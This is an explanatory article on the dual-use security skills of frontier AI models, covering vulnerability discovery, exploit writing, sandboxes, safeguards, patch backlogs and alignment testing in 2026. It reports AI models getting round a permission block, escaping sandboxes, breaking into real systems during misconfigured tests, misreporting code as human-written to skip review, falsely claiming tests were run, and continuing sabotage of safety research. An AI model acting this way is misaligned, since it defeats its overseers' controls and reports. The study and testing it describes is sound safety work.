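# Dual-use trade-offs in frontier AI models with strong security capabilities

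## What a security-capable AI model is and what it is allowed to do

A security-capable AI model is a language model that can find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, often with no human help after the first instruction. It need not specialize in security, and the leading models of 2026 are general-purpose systems that also write programs, answer questions and do office work. Their security skill is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both defense and attack. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief break in.

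On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, and kept it from general release. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model to report its capabilities and safety tests. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". Alignment here means how far a model's conduct matches what its developer and users legitimately intend, including limits they did not spell out. In the same paragraph Anthropic wrote that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. The two statements seem hard to reconcile, but Anthropic explained that people give a more skilled model harder work and more freedom, so its rare lapses can do more damage.

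"Greatest" was a comparison with earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its rating. Its *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low" and attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

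### An agent checks a company's code

Suppose a company makes appointment-booking software for clinics and asks an AI agent to check the code for security flaws. An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure from Anthropic's own tests that the check could follow. An engineer puts the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gives the agent a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with the steps to reproduce it. Another agent checks whether the reported flaw is real and worth attention.

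Suppose the agent discovers that one kind of booking request makes the server return other patients' records. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that could let someone crash it, read its data or take control of it. A program that sends the request and collects the records is an exploit, a working method of causing such an effect. The agent may well write one, since a working exploit is the best proof that the flaw is real. But many vulnerabilities never lead to one. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

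Until the agent reports the flaw, it is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker. After the report, the company writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the vulnerability, and sends it to the clinics as an update. Once the flaw is public, it becomes an N-day, and anyone can read about it while some clinics have yet to install the patch. Either stage can last a long time. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, the maintainers of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic's team had found with the model. This was partly because, as a precaution, the team had human specialists check the most serious reports before passing them on.

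### Permissions, autonomy and the sandbox

The harm the agent could do during this check depends on its permissions, which are the tools, accounts, data and networks that the company lets it use. The company could limit it to a copy of the code on an isolated machine, or give it access to the live server, the clinics' database and the open internet.

An agent's autonomy is how long and how freely it acts without a person approving its steps. This is set separately from its permissions, so an engineer could closely supervise an agent with wide permissions or let one with very few run unattended for a weekend. The engineer could approve every command, or could go home and read the result in the morning. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a serious flaw and woke to a complete, working exploit.

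Anthropic's risk update gives an example of the access a trusted model gets. Staff used Mythos Preview across research, model training and security, sometimes with frequent human involvement and sometimes without. The model could use computing resources but could not manage access controls, which determine who or what may enter a system. Even so, Anthropic concluded that it could not rely on limited permissions alone to rule out any of the routes to serious harm it had examined.

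The isolated container in the example is a sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep a model's actions away from real systems. A sandbox is itself software that people have to set up, so it can have flaws or be set up incorrectly. Outside testers checked whether an early version of Mythos Preview could escape from sandboxes, and Anthropic published the results. The model was very good at getting out through known vulnerabilities or set-up errors, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. The test runs were limited, and Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

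An agent that gets out of its sandbox has reached a network it should not have reached, but escaping does not by itself copy the model anywhere. The machine the agent operates is normally separate from the machines that run the model and store its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

### Cyber safeguards, and how Fable differs from Mythos

Developers try to make a model behave well in two ways. Safety training changes the model itself, so it tends to decline harmful requests. Cyber safeguards are filters and monitoring around the model that block dangerous security work regardless of how the model would have answered. The filters are mostly classifiers, programs that sort each exchange by how dangerous it looks.

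For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sorted security work by how likely it is to have a legitimate purpose. Looking for vulnerabilities, as the booking company asks, is "dual use" because people mostly do it for good reasons, though it can cause harm. Writing exploits is "high risk dual use" because it has some legitimate purposes but could do great damage in the wrong hands. Building a computer worm, which spreads by itself between machines, is "prohibited use" because hardly anyone has a good reason to do it. Anthropic only monitored Mythos Preview for these categories and did not block exchanges that a classifier flagged, since every user was a vetted partner. For generally available models, it planned to block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, exploit writing.

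Because of that plan, one model has two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations with the same weights. Fable is the public version and has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for approved organisations, and Anthropic has loosened or removed the safeguards that would interfere with their work.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user so. Programmers who use Anthropic's standard interface get a refusal with a stated reason by default. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledges that some of the flagged requests were harmless. Because of these safeguards, Fable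 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tests, although its weights hold all the skill of Mythos 5. Mythos 5's scores are therefore the ones that measure the model's ability, since Fable 5's reflect only what a member of the public can get it to do.

The line between the two versions has since moved. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, so the booking company could now have its code checked without special approval. Other risky security work still sets off the filters. According to Anthropic's product page for the current version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Opus 4.8 still answers most of the cybersecurity requests that the filters catch. Security teams that need more access can apply to a verification programme, which has had three levels of access since October, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the page for the defensive scheme through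 which Mythos Preview first reached its partners. Mythos 5.2 probably has looser safeguards, since Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" and its programme offers reduced blocking, although *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as lacking them.

These are the models that recur in the evidence from 2026. The dates for 5.1 and 5.2 come from the 5.1 system card and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, makes the two GPT models.

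| Model | Date | Place in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | In use by March 2026 | Anthropic's leading model before Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Selected organisations only |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | First public version of a model in the Mythos class, with its restricted twin |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Successors, again with identical weights |
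| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Anthropic's current top model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before the GPT-6 series | Earlier OpenAI model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | OpenAI's current flagship |

### Capture-the-flag tests

Much of what developers know about a model's security skills comes from capture-the-flag tests, which human security specialists also use for competition and training. The developer gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that a piece of secret text, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model must choose its own method to break into that machine and retrieve the text. Scoring is easy because the developer only has to check whether the model produced the right text.

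Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the company's first tests of this sort to February 2025. The company began with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges. Little more than a year later, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran, succeeding on all ten attempts at each. A test that a model always passes is of little use for measuring the next model, so testing has shifted to real software and to cyber ranges, which are whole practice networks. Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete one particular simulated attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a range that imitated an operational-technology environment, the kind of system that runs industrial equipment. None of these networks had active defenders,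 so the successes are evidence about small, weakly guarded organisations, not well-defended ones.

Developers run such tests with the cyber safeguards switched off to learn what the underlying model can do. A test of Fable 5 with its filters on would mostly have measured Opus 4.8. Developers also need the unfiltered result to decide how strong the filters must be, since anyone who gets past them can use the model's full capabilities. The models in the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026 still had their safety training, but the company uses "helpful-only" versions without it for some other tests.

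With the filters off, safety depends heavily on the sandbox. In its July review, Anthropic found three incidents in which that barrier was missing. The test machines had internet access by mistake, and Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Such an error is hard for a model to notice from the test itself, because the task is an explicit order to attack and designers commonly fill the practice network with realistic details, so a realistic appearance is not clear evidence that a target is real.

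### Three sources of harm

Suppose patient records from the clinics end up on the internet after the code check. One possible explanation is misuse, meaning that a person took the agent's exploit, or asked for a new one, and used it to steal the records. In that case the model did what its user wanted, and the fault lies with the user. Cyber safeguards and restricted access exist mainly to prevent this. Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview off the market largely because attackers might misuse its skills.

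The agent may instead have made an honest mistake. Its patch may have fixed one vulnerability and introduced another, or the engineer may have told it that the live server was a test copy with made-up patient records, and nothing on the server showed that this was false. Better reliability, meaning how consistently a model completes a task correctly, reduces errors like the bad patch but not errors caused by the engineer's false information.

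The agent may instead have exceeded its authority knowingly or carelessly. For example, it may have needed a password to finish the check, found an administrator's password in a stray file, and used it to enter a server that the engineer had told it to leave alone. Any action beyond what the model was authorised to do is out of bounds, even if it is an honest mistake. An honest mistake differs from knowing or careless overreach in the information the model had. Anthropic reports a clear case of such overreach from internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview. A control blocked the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate but then tried to get round it, until another control stopped it.

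Anthropic calls many such actions reckless, meaning that the model pursues a task despite signs that doing so could cause harm, even if its only aim is to finish the task. The company says it uses the word somewhat loosely and generally doesn't mean to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning.

The "alignment-related risk" described in April 2026 mostly concerns this last source of harm. The risk update excludes honest mistakes and intentional misuse, but includes plainly undesirable actions whether or not the model intends the resulting danger. The system card uses a slightly broader definition that includes dangerous misunderstandings of a user's request. A low alignment risk rating therefore doesn't measure what a criminal could do with the same model.

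Real cases can move from one source to another partway through. The agent that believes the live server is a copy starts with an honest mistake. Then it finds records with today's date, and a clinic's receptionist replies to one of its test messages. If it continues without weighing these signs, it has become careless. If it weighs them but explains each one away as a realistic touch by whoever built the copy, its reasoning is biased, because it is reading the evidence selectively to justify continuing with the task.

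## Why the same skill finds, fixes and exploits software flaws

The agent that checks the clinics' booking software has to do much of an attacker's work before anyone can fix a flaw. It has to find the programmer's mistake, work out which request would trigger it, and send that request to see what happens. The same knowledge lets a programmer write a patch or an attacker start writing an exploit.

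### From reading code to a working exploit

Before searching a program with Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that handles logins or data from the internet would get a 5. They then ran many agents at once, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated files.

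Each agent repeatedly guesses and tests, like the agent that checks the booking software. For example, it may suspect that a function never checks the size of the data it receives, and try an input that would cause an error if so. The April tests concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its own space in memory. Checking tools catch these errors as they happen, so the agent gets a clear result. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports from Opus 4.6, and all of them described real flaws.

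Logic errors are harder to confirm, because nothing crashes when a login page lets in an unauthorized user. The agent has to understand what the page is meant to do and notice that the code does something else. Mythos Preview could do this too and found several ways to log in without a password, but Carlini and colleagues had no equally reliable tool for checking such reports.

Repair and attack require different work once the agent has an input that triggers the flaw. To repair the flaw, the agent changes the code so that the input does no harm, and checks that everything else still works. An attacker can't change the code and has to turn the error into control over the machine. A crash alone doesn't give that control, so the attacker has to find a way to read or change chosen data, and then get past the defences in browsers and operating systems. This often takes more than one flaw. In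 nearly a dozen cases, Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws to go from an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine to full control of it.

Defenders sometimes need to write an exploit to learn how serious a flaw is. In FreeBSD, an operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw that looked unexploitable in the source code because a standard protection normally stops that kind of error. The model then wrote a working exploit, which showed that the protection did not apply in that part of the program. Someone ranking flaws only by reading the code could have given this one a low priority.

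### A collision at 65,535

The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, the video library, shows how small the original mistake can be. The common H.264 video format divides each frame into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. While smoothing the picture, FFmpeg sometimes has to read a neighbouring block, but only if that block is in the same slice. It therefore keeps a table that records the slice number for each block position.

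Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and can run into the billions. FFmpeg fills the empty table with 65,535 to mean that no slice owns the position yet. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so their slice numbers never come near that value, but the code did not limit the counter to numbers below it. A block in a slice numbered 65,535 could therefore match the empty entry beside it, and FFmpeg would treat a block that does not exist as a real neighbour. It would then write outside its own memory and crash.

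The marker value dates from 2003, and a rewrite of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Researchers had since tested FFmpeg heavily with fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random files and check for crashes. These tests ran the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem, because a random file will hardly ever contain a frame with so many slices. Someone reading the code, however, can see that the two numbers have different sizes.

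A programmer could fix this flaw by capping the counter or enlarging the table's entries. The flaw is much less useful to an attacker, because it writes only a few bytes in the wrong place. Users who install updates no longer have it. The forum user nicolaasjan reported in *FFmpeg thanks Anthropic's Claude Mythos for real 16-year bug fix* that FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic for sending working patches. The search took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and found several other important flaws in the same library.

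### What Anthropic measured in April 2026

The clearest of the April tests measured exploiting flaws separately from finding them. Opus 4.6 had already found a set of vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox 147 that runs the code on web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them all in the next version. Anthropic then asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to turn these known flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway to control another 29 times. These figures count attempts, and many of the 181 successes presumably exploited the same flaws.

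A second test covered about 1,000 open-source projects, with one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. Anthropic graded the worst crash the model caused on five tiers, from a simple crash to complete control over what the program does next. The older model, Opus 4.6, reached tier 1 in at least 150 cases and tier 2 in about 100, with a single crash at tier 3 and none above it. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the first two tiers and a handful at the third and fourth, and took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

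Searching on this scale is cheap compared with expert labour. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the total is a fairer measure of the cost.

Anthropic also had security contractors check 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The model's ratings were less accurate in a larger sample. By late May, Anthropic and outside firms it hired had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating, so someone still has to read the reports and decide what to fix first.

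### Could a developer remove the dangerous part?

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to break into software, according to Carlini and colleagues. They attribute the skill to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same gains made the model better at patching. If they are right, removing the skill would probably make the model worse at ordinary coding, because exploit writing depends on knowing how programs use memory, following a long chain of consequences and persisting for hours, and companies want a coding agent to be good at all three. Exploit writing may not need much originality either, since the flaws Mythos Preview exploited were new but the techniques it used were already well known.

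Opus 4.6 complicates this argument. It found serious flaws almost everywhere Anthropic looked, but its success rate at writing exploits on its own was near zero. A model can therefore be very good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them, and a developer could in principle aim for that combination.

Later tests suggest that the combination was a temporary stage as models improved. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, and divides exploitation into 16 capabilities that a program can check. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made progress towards control inside V8's own sandbox. Only Mythos Preview reliably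 escaped the sandbox, and it gained full control on 21 of the 41 flaws.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they gave models recent security patches and asked them to exploit the flaws the patches had fixed. Opus 4.8, a newer public model, came close to Mythos Preview at triggering the flaws but was far behind at exploiting them.

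| Task in the tests by Xiao and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger the flaw, 18 Firefox patches | 11 | 14 |
| Write a working exploit, same patches | 2 | 8 |
| Trigger the flaw, 21 Windows patches | 15 | 18 |
| Gain full control, same patches | 0 | 8 |

In several of the Windows attempts, Opus 4.8 had most of the pieces of an exploit and failed only to combine them. It seems more likely that the model was slightly weaker in a general ability than that it lacked a separate skill for attack, which fits Anthropic's explanation.

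This still falls short of proof, because Anthropic's statement does not specify how much security material the model's general training contained, and two skills that improve together may still be separable. A direct test would compare how well two copies of a model repair software, with one copy trained without exploit techniques or made to unlearn them. Carlini and colleagues report no such comparison. Even if that copy repaired software equally well, defenders could not use it to write exploits that show which flaws are serious, as Anthropic's model did with FreeBSD.

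### How big the jump was

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits if its model looks impressive. The research institute Epoch AI tested the claim against all the public evidence it could find in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead, with a wide 90% interval of three to thirteen months, but even the low end is a real jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

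The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview reached its first partners. But those partners also received up to $100 million in credits to use the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws given the same budget.

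There is some evidence that other tools would have found the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE claims that even small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one in a large program. FFmpeg is perhaps a better comparison. The security firm depthfirst used its own agent to find 21 new flaws there for about $1,000, according to Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE*, and developers have patched all of them.

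Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, both of which matter when people have to read every report. It does better partly because it can write an exploit to check whether a suspected flaw is real, so its skill at attack also makes it more useful for defence.

Later models have produced different figures, but the overall pattern has changed little. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the tasks in CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated end-to-end attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic called the overall improvement over Mythos Preview modest. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, writes that the company reports Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws and less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled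 tests.

Anthropic was not the only company with this level of skill for long, though accounts conflict on how closely OpenAI's models matched Mythos. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests suggesting that GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's security version of GPT-5.5, was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5. It explained that some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that both models scored too close to the maximum on several older benchmarks to show a difference. Both accounts predate OpenAI's current GPT-6.2 Astra.

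### Patches as a guide for attackers

A patch protects the users who install it, but it also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. They can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed and work out what was wrong. This used to be slow, specialised work, which gave users time to update. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it.

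Xiao and colleagues measured how much time users have to install a fix before a model can exploit the flaw. Firefox's source code is public, and in their sample fixes appeared there a median of 19 days before the update reached users. Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. On Windows, where the source code is secret, its eight successes cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's managed update service takes about a week to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled machines and forces a restart only on day 11. The team estimates that the model would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those machines received the update.

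Microsoft had considered 14 of the 21 flaws safe to leave for later, rating them unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these and gained full control through one in the lowest category.

These tests covered only one stage of an attack. The Firefox tests used the browser's code engine on its own, so an attack on real users would need further steps, and any attacker also has to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Isaac Evans, head of the security firm Semgrep, told Insurance Journal that Mythos was a real advance but that the alarm over it went beyond what anyone knew about its effect in practice (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026). In April, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's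 *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

Writing exploits was the step that required scarce experts, and it took them weeks. Owners of machines that can't update quickly, such as medical devices and industrial controllers, are probably the most exposed. They were already the usual victims of N-day exploits.

Attackers may be able to exploit a flaw before a patch is released. Open-source developers often agree to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but their discussions and code changes can leave public clues. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn these clues into exploits, which would make the period of secrecy much less useful.

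### The queue of unfixed flaws

Defenders benefit from a discovery only if somebody fixes the flaw. Companies have quickly fixed flaws in code they own. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, customers used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software.

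Open-source software depends largely on volunteers, and their backlog of vulnerability reports has grown. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, according to Coopersmith's (2026) message *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a known patch tripled to about 4,500. About 4,000 more findings had passed outside review but had not reached maintainers through Anthropic's reports.

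Not all of the 5,087 reports describe real problems. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent about 3,200 reports straight to maintainers without that check. The security company VulnCheck criticises the programme for this in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By its count, curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports, and only 217 findings in Anthropic's public ledger were labelled "fixed", about a third of the number of patches Anthropic gives. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the two sets of numbers and found that only part of the criticism held up. It also noted that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products.

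The disagreement makes little difference to maintainers, who have to read a report before they can reject it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The OpenJS Foundation, which registers vulnerabilities for many JavaScript projects, paused all its security work from 17 September to 6 October to give its volunteers a rest. Gascón (2026) reported in *Newsletter #017* that the foundation still published a record 34 vulnerability entries that September.

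Meanwhile, disclosure deadlines are getting shorter. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists, and will cut this to 30 days in 2028, according to Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. The deadline puts pressure on companies that have been slow to act, but if an overloaded volunteer misses it, Project Zero will still publish the details before a patch exists.

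Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, but attackers to have it for a while if developers release such models carelessly. They compare the models with fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers and which are now a routine part of defence. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer finds crashes that an expert must then turn into exploits, whereas Mythos Preview does both. Evidence from 2026 suggests that defenders have the advantage when they control their code and can update their users within days. Many other defenders were probably worse off by November than in April, although recorded attacks remained rare. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attackers using two of them.

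### Proving that a flaw cannot exist

Patching flaws one at a time never shows that none are left, and an attacker needs only one. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, and a computer checks every step of the proof. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced such proofs for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test tries many random inputs to look for a crash, while the matching proof shows that no input below a certain size can cause one. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and while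 writing them Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. Where a proof applies, a better attacking model has no advantage, because the kind of flaw it would look for is absent.

The proofs cover only 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V chips, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Most phones and servers use other kinds of chip. A proof also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating correctly what the program should do. The clinics' booking server returned other patients' records without crashing, so a proof that it cannot crash would have missed the flaw. To catch it, the company would have had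 to write down who may see which record, then prove that the server obeys that rule.

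## What alignment and reliability mean, and how they changed as security skill rose

Alignment covers unwritten limits as well as written ones. The clinics' booking company can specify who may see which patient record, but nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone while it repairs the server. Reliability concerns only the task itself, so an agent can be highly reliable while breaking rules its users care about.

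### When a finished task counts against the agent

Suppose the company's agent has patched every flaw so far, and its latest patch needs a second review before release. Code written by a person skips that review, so the agent labels the patch as an engineer's work. The patch is good and reaches the clinics on time. A test that counts working patches would record a success, even though the agent avoided a review the company wanted. Anthropic's June system card describes Mythos 5 similarly trying to claim that a human wrote its code in order to avoid a second review.

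A different agent might edit only its assigned files, ask before restarting anything, and admit when it is stuck, which happens with about half the flaws. This agent is well aligned, but its lack of programming skill makes it unreliable.

Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 saying that it had tested its work end to end when it had not. This was a reliability failure if the model had lost track of what it had done, but an alignment failure if it lied. An engineer can't tell which from the message, and the program is untested in both cases.

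The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), which tests frontier models for the British government, defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". This definition ties alignment closely to reliability. "Reliably" here describes conduct, so a model that respects a limit nine times out of ten is not well aligned, regardless of how many tasks it finishes.

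Refusing misuse is separate from following instructions, since an agent can stay within its instructions and still help a thief. But developers tend to count refusal as part of alignment. Anthropic's overall score for misaligned behaviour combines help with human misuse and harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative, so the score alone doesn't show whether the two changed in opposite directions. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored slightly worse overall than Opus 5, a model from Anthropic's less powerful Opus line. According to Anthropic, it cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and more easily accepted claims of authorisation that it could not check. But it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

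Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, shows a similar split. Anthropic reports that, in tests without the production filters, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model compared, and also refused malicious requests least often. Yet it seldom exceeded its own limits when given the chance in a test described below.

### What the tests ask of a model

A task with no permitted solution separates alignment from reliability, because the right response is to stop and say so. For example, Anthropic may ask a model to forward an email that does not exist. The model should ask the user what to do. If it writes the missing email itself and forwards that, it fails the test, even though the result looks like what the user requested. Anthropic also sets impossible programming problems, and found that Mythos Preview cheated less often than earlier Claude models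 on both kinds of task.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a security test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying until it ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. On a solvable task, the same persistence would have made the model more reliable.

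For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also built a test for destructive actions. The agent takes over a half-finished job that is hard to complete without side effects. It can't reach a person for guidance, and time is short. Another model simulates the result of each command. The agent fails if it destroys something or takes a serious risk without permission. It also fails if it gives up without looking properly for a safe alternative, because otherwise a model that refused to do anything would get a perfect score.

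Mythos Preview failed in 0.8% of these trials, taking destructive actions in 0.3% and giving up too easily in 0.5%. Both rates were the lowest of any model in a comparison that went back to Opus 4.5.

In a companion test, Anthropic's researchers collected real internal coding sessions in which Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each session off just before that action and asked both models for the next step. Mythos Preview chose a destructive step less often, but the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used. Tests like this also cover only dangers that someone has already seen, so a new model that misbehaved just as badly as an older one in unfamiliar situations would look safer than it was.

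Anthropic's broadest test is an automated audit in which one model investigates another. The investigator receives one of about 1,150 scenario descriptions, plays the user, invents or supplies the tools, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the result on several dozen qualities, including deception, help with misuse and reckless use of tools. Each model goes through about 2,300 investigations. Anthropic used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview as investigator and judge. Mythos Preview therefore partly examined itself, but Anthropic saw no sign that it favoured itself.

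In this audit, attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as attempts to misuse Opus 4.6, and behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half. A model can easily improve its misuse score by refusing more harmless requests, but Mythos Preview did not refuse more of them.

### The scores through 2026

Security skill rose with almost every later release, while conduct got slightly worse and then recovered. The table compares Anthropic's results for the strongest models.

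| Model | Security skill | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Reproduced 83% of known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark; Opus 4.6 managed 67% | Better than Opus 4.6 on nearly all measures |
| Mythos 5, June | Modestly above Mythos Preview | Slightly behind Mythos Preview, about level with Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | At least equal to Mythos 5 | Better than Mythos 5, slightly worse than Opus 5 |
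| Opus 5.5, 22 September | At least equal to Mythos 5.1 | Rarely left a weakened sandbox, but refused few malicious requests |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Above Opus 5.5 at rediscovering known flaws | Rarely left a weakened sandbox, but often suspected a test |

Even the April results had exceptions. Outside testers never saw Mythos Preview sabotage safety research unprompted. But when they started it partway through sessions in which an assistant was already sabotaging the research, the later of two test versions continued in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its output did not match its private reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. This situation may rarely arise in practice, because some model has to begin the sabotage first. Anthropic called it a fairly narrow weakness.

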